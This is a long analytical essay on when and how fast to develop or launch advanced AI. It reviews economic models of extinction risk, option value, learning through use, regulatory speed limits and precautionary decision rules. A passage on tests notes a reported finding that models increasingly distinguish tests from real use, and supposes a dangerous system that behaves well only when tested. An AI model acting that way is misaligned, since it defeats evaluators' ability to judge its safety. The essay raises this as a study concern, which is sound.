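The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a coefficient, which is 1 when each doubling of consumption brings the same gain and higher when extra consumption loses value faster. With a coefficient of 2, the planner should stop using the AI after about 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner shouldn't use the AI at all with either coefficient.

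Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the answer depends on this assumption. In their model, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might give up transformative AI if the danger couldn't be removed completely. The result can reverse only if extra consumption can raise well-being in a single year without limit. Even then, the planner would still pay a remarkably large amount for safety.

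Jones's planner accepts a much greater risk of extinction if AI will extend lives than if it will only make people richer. People who are already very rich gain little from more money, but they still gain a lot from living longer.

Small technical details can also change the results. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers pauses during which safety improves. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had kept the program from finding the best pauses. With the error corrected, pausing is the best option in some of the cases.

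### The danger of standing still

Jones's planner is safe after giving up AI, but real people would still live with nuclear weapons and other existing dangerous technologies. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that technological progress can make people safer in this situation, even if some new technologies are dangerous.

Faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the time people spend at a dangerous stage. Suppose the world has a 0.5% chance of extinction each year until it develops better defences. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 22%, but if progress is twice as fast, the total falls to about 12%. Progress also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution do when countries grow rich. In earlier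 work, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is now in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend heavily on preventing it.

Faster progress can still be more dangerous in the short run. Goff (2025), summarising the argument, notes that it may even shorten a civilisation's average survival time while raising the civilisation's chance of surviving in the long run. This can happen because faster progress brings some disasters forward but also gives more civilisations a chance to reach lasting safety.

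Step risks do not accumulate with time. If researchers must run ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is just under 10% whether they take ten years or one. But if they rush and each experiment becomes twice as dangerous, the total rises to about 18%. In that case, according to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may have an upper limit, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

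Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against stopping all technological progress, and much weaker against delaying one dangerous machine while work on defences continues. The 2024 version of their paper considers a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all kinds of technology, including protective ones. The argument doesn't show that companies should build superintelligence sooner, because it doesn't cover a race that speeds up AI while safety research and biological defences advance at their old pace.

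### Who should choose

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the statistician Olle Häggström objects that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody has asked humanity to consent to AI development. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar point in the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In Kulveit's view, the calculation gives the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants, even though the comparison with surgery seems to respect the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without giving up the right to decide. He also thinks the processes that settle the outcome will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate,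 so the main question may be which way different people would want to nudge them.

The reply is fair as a defence of the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is still misleading. A surgeon operates on one patient, while a launch would endanger eight billion people whose interests differ. The person with a 10% yearly chance of dying would accept a 50% risk that the healthy 20-year-old would refuse, so a decision based on an average can't match what both would choose.

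Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He suggests that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. But launching sooner would still risk the lives of young people who would rather wait, so giving the worst off extra weight doesn't remove the need for consent.

Another critic compared a launch with a 97% risk to a hypothetical government plan to give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The two would raise average life expectancy by the same amount, but almost everybody would find the plan horrifying. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives. Both differences matter, but a third favours the plan, because its survivors could have children and continue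 human civilisation, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

### What people want besides a long life

Häggström and Kulveit object that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, which most don't understand very well now. He agrees that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis, but he had set that subject aside.

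Concern for future generations is hard to set aside because it can greatly change how long it is best to wait. One forum reader repeated Bostrom's calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people do best to wait 8 months and can expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

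The 112 years these people would sacrifice is almost three times as long as the average person now has left. But they would give it up from a life expectancy of more than a thousand years, and in return they would cut the risk of extinction by two thirds. They could think that worthwhile without caring about their distant descendants as much as about themselves.

The forum's participants disagreed about how much people care about the long-term future. The user habryka cited policies on nuclear waste and climate change, which look decades or centuries ahead, as evidence that they do. Another participant replied that people are having fewer children and spend little on preventing extinction, and cited a survey in which most people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might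 ever live.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that governments give future people no weight. Habryka also observed that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. If they had, people today might not exist. Bostrom defended his approach by saying that a complete moral view may have several parts, and that philosophers can learn from studying them one at a time. Häggström finds such disclaimers inadequate, because politicians and AI executives may remember the advice to hurry and forget the assumptions behind it.

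### Doubts about the promised long life

Bostrom admitted to his critics that he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but said his fuller models don't depend much on it. The formula supports this claim. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would rise only from 44% to 45% even if successful superintelligence made people immortal.

The assumption that everyone would receive the treatment matters more. If only one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the rest still lived 40, the average would be about 54 years, and an immediate launch would raise the average above 40 only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 25%. Almost everyone would be risking death so that a few others could live longer.

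People might also live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled people's average remaining lifespan to 80 years, the acceptable risk in the main example would fall from 19% to about 10%, and the best wait would rise from 9.5 years to about 15.6. Bostrom agrees that if people could see such a breakthrough coming, they would have a strong reason to wait. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is, although he examines much smaller influences in detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

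Some critics object instead to the assumption that failure means a quick death. A cruel ruler who controlled a superintelligence might keep people alive in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as living 1,400 good years is good, an immediate launch would be worthwhile only if the risk of failure were below about 49%, even with no discounting. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of building one, but this follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

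The calculations also depend on two numbers that nobody knows, the present risk and the rate at which research is reducing it. Suppose the risk today is 20%. In Bostrom's first timing model, people should launch immediately if research reduces the risk by 1% a year, but wait 2.6 years if it reduces it by 50% a year. Someone who can't tell which rate is right might learn more by waiting, but people would go on dying in the meantime.

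## When waiting to learn is worth it

Waiting for better information means losing lives and benefits in the meantime, so it is worthwhile only if people learn enough to make up for the loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed how to compare that loss with the value of learning when the choice is irreversible.

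In the simplest case, a landowner can develop a piece of wild land now, or leave it alone and decide next year. Development can't be undone, so an owner who will know more next year has a reason to wait, even if development looks profitable on average. The land's option value comes from being able to use that knowledge.

Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no gain and does a single irreversible harm of 100. Deploying it now has an expected gain of 18 and an expected harm of 10, so it is worth 8. If people wait one period and learn whether it is safe, they will deploy it only if it is. That gives them a 90% chance of gaining 10, so waiting is worth 9.

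If people wait and learn nothing, they still face the 10% chance of harm, but with only one period of gains left. Deploying would then lose 1 on average, so they would do better to give up the technology, which makes waiting worth 0. The OECD points out that delay has this kind of value only if people might learn more. Ord warns that the arrival date of transformative AI may stay unclear until it arrives, so a government that waits to know the date may gain nothing. The government has a better chance of learning whether a particular system is safe.

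Economists use "option value" for two different numbers. The first is how much more waiting and learning is worth than waiting without learning, which is 9 in the example. This is the value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind. The second, used in the theory of business investment, is how much more waiting and learning is worth than deploying now, which is only 1. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures are equivalent, but they differ in this example, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts. A government that could deploy today should use the second measure.

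That number is small here because waiting avoids an expected harm of 10 but gives up an expected gain of 9. If the truth took two periods to emerge and the technology would be useful for many more, waiting would give up an expected gain of 18 to avoid the same expected harm of 10. In the two-period example, if the chance of harm were 5%, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting would be worth 9.5. Waiting is better there only if the chance of harm is above about 9%.

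People seem to follow the same logic in laboratory experiments. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that people who expected more information chose positions that were easier to reverse, as Henry had predicted.

The case for waiting is weaker when people can choose how much of something to use, as they can with AI, because they can plan to cut back once they know more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a substance that might be toxic. They found that expecting to learn more justifies using less of it today only if people's "prudence", roughly how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. This condition fails with the risk-aversion coefficient of 2 that made Jones's planner stop using AI after 4.5 years.

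### Learning as time passes

How fast people should adopt AI depends on how they learn about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about these dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In its model, a planner decides when each industry should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some industries using it will be unable to switch back.

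Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

An industry should switch when its gain this year exceeds the loss it risks by switching:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

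Here N and O are the industry's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which those technologies improve. μ is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The damage is δ times the output, and ρ is people's discount rate. The first term in the brackets is the old output that a trapped industry would lose for good, and the second is the damage it would go on doing, minus what it would still produce.

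Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% and η at one half, with damage between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

People should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. At 2.6% growth, dividing by ρ − g_N (the discount rate minus the growth rate) makes the permanent damage worth about 71 times the first year's damage, and at 3.8% growth, 500 times. Waiting also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. Adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but only about 30% of industries should be using it after 40 years. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be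 smaller than the new technology's output.

These dates are illustrations, since nobody knows the right values. The model also fits limited harms better than catastrophe, because in the model an industry suffers no damage until it adopts the technology. A dangerous AI system in one laboratory could kill people in every industry, so introducing AI slowly from one industry to the next would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

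Companies would adopt the technology faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to the damage it could do to others, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people discover harms only by using AI. If a technology is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first of the model's two periods equals the share of people who use it.

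Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, but also does damage of 50 per period if the technology is harmful. If people can learn nothing, they should allow full use only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If they learn through use and can stop at any time, full use is worthwhile up to a chance of about 33%. At 30%, for example, the first period loses 5 on average, but people then know whether the technology is harmful, and a 70% chance of gaining another 10 is worth 7.

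If people can't stop using a technology once they start, finding out whether it is harmful helps only those who haven't started. At a 15% chance of harm, a regulator who can't learn anything should let everyone use the technology, while one who learns from its use should let only about 71% of people start. At a 22% chance, the first regulator should let no one use it, while the second should let about 44% of people start. The prospect of learning therefore makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one more willing to experiment.

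The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period use in Gans's model, compared with having no way to learn.

| How people learn | They can stop using it | They can't stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More use | Less use by optimists; pessimists may allow more |
| Without use | No change | Less use by optimists; no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation belongs in the bottom right of the table. Their caution depends on the assumptions that people can learn without using the technology and that some users can't stop once they start. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, but leave this for later work. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the example of genetically modified organisms to make a point close to Gans's, that the case for waiting can disappear if people can learn only by making an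 irreversible commitment.

Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave over several years. AI in schools is similar, because it may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but may also give them new ways to learn.

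Gans's argument is persuasive for such harms. It is much weaker for catastrophe, because the regulator in Gans's model always has a second period in which to act on what it has learned. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, learning through use comes too late, and people have to rely on tests and on near misses with weaker systems.

A limited trial has some of the advantages of both. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or try it out in a controlled setting before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects. However, a trial with a thousand users may miss harms that appear only when millions use a system.

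### Speed limits

A regulator may also not know what an AI company is learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a company that learns privately as it develops a technology, and wants to take it further than society does. The danger, which the paper calls "weak optimism", is that the company becomes more confident that the technology is safe, but not confident enough that society should want it to continue. Suppose that another year of development brings 10 if the technology is safe and does 100 of harm if it isn't, but the company bears only 20 of that harm. The company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 33%, while society should want it to stop unless the chance is below 9%. If several quiet years lower the company's estimate from 30% to 15%, it will keep going even though society should want it to stop.

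Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fixed entry fee and a hard limit on development work best in the worst case. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst-case harm to society is unbounded, because the company always learns just enough to carry on. With a fixed fee, the company pays nothing extra for going further below the limit, so it is free to respond to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, society should want it to stop too. The regulator can raise the limit as it learns more.

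*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning over time. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on that scale, which the regulator can raise over time depending on what it has learned. For example, the ceiling might be 10 units this year and rise to 15 next year if the evidence is good, but stay at 10 if it is bad. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how far it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information.

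This limit has the best worst-case guarantee of any rule they consider. A rule's guarantee is the worst that society could do under it, whatever the company learns and however much more willing the company is than society to take risks. Suppose one rule is worth 20 to society if the company learns a lot and −5 if it learns little, while another is worth 8 and 3. The second has the better guarantee, 3 rather than −5, even though the first may be better on average.

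The first part of the proof is that no rule can guarantee a better result than the plan the regulator would choose for itself, because the company might know no more than the regulator. The harder part is to show that the speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. A company stays below the limit because it has learned something worrying or wants to be able to respond to bad news later. Since the company is more eager than society to scale up, society gains whenever the company prefers to hold back.

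Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace. A regulator might threaten some other penalty today and prefer to drop it next year, and a company that foresaw this would ignore the threat. The speed limit avoids this problem because it always matches what the regulator would choose at the time. The result still holds if people can use the extra time to make the technology less harmful, for instance through safety research.

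The theorem has demanding assumptions. The technology must be either good, so that more is always better, or bad, so that more is always worse. The company must know at least as much as the regulator, which is realistic for most AI developers. The company must also lose from a bad technology, even if it loses less than society does. This last assumption excludes some important cases. Acemoglu and Lensman observe that disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A company that profits in this way might reach the limit even when it knew the technology was bad.

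Nobody in the model can break the limit either, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. With hindsight, they think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from building them. The second reason is stronger, because a few years without a disaster are the sort of evidence that produces weak optimism.

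### A rule instead of a launch date

Bostrom applies the same idea to the launch of superintelligence. The formula for the best waiting time assumes that people know how dangerous the machine is, but in a further model they have to run tests to find out. When the machine is ready, its chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the machine fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

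Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If we ignore the effect of the safety work, one pass lowers the risk to about 20%, while one failure raises it to about 80%. After two passes, the risk is about 12%. People who fix a launch date in advance would launch that day whatever the results. The best plan is instead a rule for whether to launch or keep working after every possible series of results.

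Under the best rule, people launch early if the machine keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. If the machine was fairly safe to begin with, they typically launch within a year or two. Testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch.

The improvement is small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. By the time ten more tests are done, safety work has already removed almost 90% of the risk, so most of the reassurance comes from that work rather than from the tests. Real tests might be more useful than the modeled ones if they also showed researchers what to fix.

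### Whether the tests are good enough

Bostrom's tests are much better at detecting terrible systems than at telling moderate risks apart. A system with a 10% risk passes each test 90% of the time, and one with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time. If the two were equally likely at first, two passes make the safer system about twenty times as likely as the other. But a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If the system's risk didn't change between tests, it would take about 20 passes in a row to make a 10% risk ten times as likely as a 20% one, again starting from equal odds.

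How useful these tests are depends on how much risk people will accept. A person who cares only about living a long life, and would launch at a 19% risk, mainly needs to rule out the terrible systems. Someone who counts future generations may want a risk of about 1%. The tests are almost useless to that person, because it would take about 56 passes to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk with the same confidence.

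Even in the two-period example, waiting is better than deploying now only if the test is very accurate. A test with no false alarms must catch more than 90% of harmful technologies, and a test that catches all of them must wrongly flag fewer than one in nine safe ones.

These calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish between the two. If a dangerous system always recognised tests and behaved well in them, people would learn nothing about its safety from the results. Waiting for more tests of the same kind would then be no better than waiting without learning.

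### Whether people can reverse deployment

The case for waiting is also weaker if people can undo most of the harm. If they could repair half the damage in the two-period example, waiting would avoid an expected harm of only 5 but still give up an expected gain of 9, so they should deploy immediately.

A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, but not if the company has published the weights. Even a system that is technically easy to switch off may become hard to withdraw if people come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman think it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary schools even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

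Knowledge is even harder to take back. As Koh and Sanguanmoo observe, people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. A developer can refuse to release a dangerous model, but if others learn how it was made, the refusal may only delay its spread. Decisions about the riskiest research may therefore have to be made before anyone does it, when the evidence is weakest.

People also need something to switch to. Gans notes that military needs shaped early choices about nuclear power, which passed over designs that might have been safer and more efficient. If every AI company has spent years on one design by the time its dangers become clear, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it. Gans therefore suggests that governments fund research on other designs, even if one dominates the market.

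Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. The calculation already includes this loss in the gain lost by waiting, so the irreversibility of deployment isn't enough to justify delay.

### Whether anyone will act on bad news

Bostrom warns that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the two-period example, waiting for even a perfect test is worse than deploying now if there is more than a 10% chance that decision-makers will ignore a bad result. The problem compounds when the test is also imperfect. If a test catches 90% of harmful technologies and decision-makers act on 90% of the warnings, they stop only 81% of the harm. Waiting is then worth 7.1, which is less than the value of deploying immediately.

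A company might ignore a warning because it has spent billions of dollars on the system, because the test result is open to argument, or because a rival may not be waiting. When developers' tests in 2025 couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, the developers added safeguards and released the models anyway.

That may have been the right choice, but it affects whether waiting for results is worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard has no drawbacks and prevents half the harm, and the developer would respond to a bad result only by adding it. Waiting for the test is then worth 4, while deploying immediately with the safeguard is worth 13. A developer who would release the system whatever the test showed should add the safeguard at once.

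## Deciding without reliable probabilities

A developer deciding whether to wait for a test needs to know how likely the system is to be harmful, but may have no estimate that anyone else would accept. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can give each outcome a probability, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates uncertainty with an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportion. A person who draws a blue ball wins $1,000, and one who draws a green ball loses $1,000. Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks the danger from AI may be similar, and sees no good basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

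Milton Friedman and other economists denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices show what odds they have in mind. Sunstein replies that choices can imply odds even when the chooser doesn't know the real ones, as the choices of his two Labradors do.

If people treat every possibility as equally likely, the probabilities depend on how they divide up the possibilities. Someone who considers only whether dangerous AI will come soon or in the distant future gives "soon" a probability of one half. Adding the possibility that it never comes lowers that to one third, even though nobody has learned anything new.

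But complete uncertainty is rare. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5%, and sometimes a range is enough to act on.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known statements of it. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, adds that anyone who proposes a risky activity should have to prove it is safe.

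The strong precautionary principle forbids any activity that might do harm until its supporters prove that it won't. Winter and Bullock point out that this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology brings some risk. They reject the principle because it doesn't account for the harm that the prohibition might do.

A milder version of the precautionary principle weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. The European Union uses this version, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act refers to it. Sunstein has called the mildest statements of the principle trivial because everyone already agrees that a lack of proof doesn't justify inaction. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that these statements rule out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever evidence is missing. The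 long delay in regulating tobacco supports his reply. But a regulator weighing these costs still needs some idea of how likely the harm is.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes taking precautions against the worst case only when a catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Another is that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions have to be paid for now and the benefits come much later.

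Two rules from decision theory are more exact and need no probabilities. The worst-loss rule, or maximin, picks the option whose worst result is the least bad. The regret rule, or minimax regret, uses the gap between an option's result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. This gap is the option's regret, and the rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

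### Three policies and two dates

Suppose a government can do nothing, prepare, or impose strict limits on AI. The table gives invented losses for each policy if dangerous AI comes soon and if it is distant.

| Policy | Loss if soon | Loss if distant | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Preparation | 40 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

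If dangerous AI comes soon, strict limits are the best policy, with a loss of 10. A government that had only prepared would lose 40, so its regret would be 30. If dangerous AI is distant, doing nothing is best, and preparation has a regret of only 5. Preparation's worst loss and greatest regret are both smaller than those of the other policies, so a government following either rule would choose it.

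Somebody willing to use probabilities would often choose preparation too. If p is the chance that dangerous AI comes soon, the expected loss is 100p with no action, 5 + 35p with preparation and 50 − 40p with strict limits. Preparation has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 8% and 60%. An official who is sure only that the chance lies between 10% and 50% can therefore choose preparation without settling on a number.

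If strict limits caused a loss of only 20 instead of 50 when dangerous AI is distant, their worst loss and greatest regret would both fall to 20, and they would be the best option under both rules. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that dangerous AI would arrive soon would still prefer preparation, which has an expected loss of 8.5, compared with 19 for strict limits. People using these rules don't have to agree on probabilities, but they will still recommend different policies if they disagree about whether the loss from strict limits would be 20 or 50.

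At a cost of 33, the two rules give different answers. The worst-loss rule chooses strict limits, because 33 is less than 40, while the regret rule chooses preparation, because 30 is less than 33. Oddly, the regret rule's choice can also change when an option it would never have chosen is removed. If parliament rules out doing nothing, preparation becomes the best remaining policy for a distant danger, so the greatest regret of strict limits falls from 33 to 28, below preparation's 30, and the regret rule switches to strict limits.

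Climate economists have used both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that the worst-loss rule is often too conservative. It cites a 2012 study by Iverson that applied the regret rule to climate policy without assigning probabilities to how strongly the climate responds to emissions or how much damage warming does.

The worst-loss rule isn't always more precautionary than the regret rule. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, or whether the lake would recover or die regardless. The greatest possible loss is 17 with treatment, because the lake might still die, and 12 without it, so people following the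 worst-loss rule would leave the lake alone. People following the regret rule would treat it, because the greatest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

Limits on AI could fail in the same way if other countries built dangerous systems regardless. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. If the limits caused a loss of 20 and did nothing to prevent a loss of 100, the total loss would be 120, compared with at most 100 from doing nothing. The worst-loss rule can therefore rule out a precaution just because it might not work.

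### When to plan for the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the worst-loss rule for a limited set of cases. In his example, one option leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and the other to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be sensible to choose the second option.

Gardiner adapts his conditions from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice. The rule applies when nobody can give reliable probabilities, the rejected options have outcomes that people could hardly accept, and people care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

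Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but AI fails the condition that people care little about the gains they would give up, because they care a great deal about cures for fatal diseases. Sunstein similarly says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

Past uses of the rule are also a reason to be careful about applying it. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster thought it suited nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". Avoiding nuclear power to prevent one frightening outcome left more people breathing coal smoke.

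Economists also object that only somebody with unlimited fear of risk would follow the rule. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a tiny chance of something terrible, even if the alternative was almost certain to be bad. Sunstein answers that this assumes people know the odds, whereas the rule is meant for cases where they don't. He accepts that the objection can succeed when people know the odds roughly, for instance that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%.

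He also warns that a society could ruin itself by following the rule everywhere. If it spent heavily to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left for a serious harm that was 90% likely.

Sunstein would therefore compare how much worse the worst case is with how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. The worst-loss rule would ban it, but few people would give up that much to avoid such a small loss. In the hardest cases, where nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be unwise, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable. He adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". This is hard to reconcile with his warning about lost benefits, because too many precautions could mean that people die of diseases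 that AI would have cured.

Policymakers without reliable probabilities can still ask how much safety a precaution would have to provide to be worthwhile. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy that limits AI to tools with one that allows AI agents able to do people's work and copy themselves. Across thousands of simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points faster per year. Giving up the agents would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's economic output.

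If people have 40 years left on average and value each year at six times a year's consumption, as in the examples from Bostrom and Jones, everyone's remaining life is worth about 240 years of consumption. If output and consumption are roughly equal, giving up agents, and those benefits with them, would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction would be larger if agents would also save lives, which a model of economic growth leaves out. Sytsma's scenario also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems.

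### Precaution against doing without AI

Sunstein has long argued that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. Any policy might do harm, including a ban, so a principle that forbids every policy that might do harm forbids every choice. Defenders reply that the principle is meant only for severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal.

The reply works better for asbestos than for AI. Nobody thinks that giving up asbestos might cause human extinction, but giving up advanced AI might do so by leaving people unable to stop a pandemic or a nuclear war. Winter and Bullock use this possibility to argue that AI's benefits may be as large as its dangers.

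Adding such a case to the loss table changes the result. Suppose again that strict limits would bring a loss of 20 if dangerous AI is distant, so both rules select them. Now add a third case, in which AI would have been safe and a pandemic arrives that only advanced AI could stop. In that case, strict limits bring a loss of 90, preparation 5 and no action 0. Both rules now select preparation again, however unlikely the pandemic is. Whoever lists the possible cases can therefore change which option the rules select.

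Gardiner's condition that threats must be credible would exclude invented disasters. But as Sunstein points out, calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. A rule meant to work without probabilities therefore needs at least rough ones to decide which disasters to consider.

The list is also bound to be incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that for the most advanced AI, people don't know all the kinds of catastrophe that could happen. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters, and that insurance experts working independently estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The two groups would repeat this regularly, and officials would use the combined results.

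Carpenter and colleagues model the exercise on an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta and specified the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, adding imagined events to the historical record gives better estimates of risk than the record alone. They also think the process could reduce excessive fear, by making experts put a low probability on an implausible story. But insurers have no past claims from AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, so the exercise could produce numbers that look more reliable than they are.

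Some harms from AI would be permanent, while most losses from delaying it would not. This is the best reply to the argument that precaution is also a reason not to delay. If people wait ten years for advanced AI and it then proves safe, they can still have its medicines and wealth. If they build it too soon and it kills everyone, the loss can't be undone. This difference is a reason to treat the two worst cases differently, even if nobody can say which is more likely.

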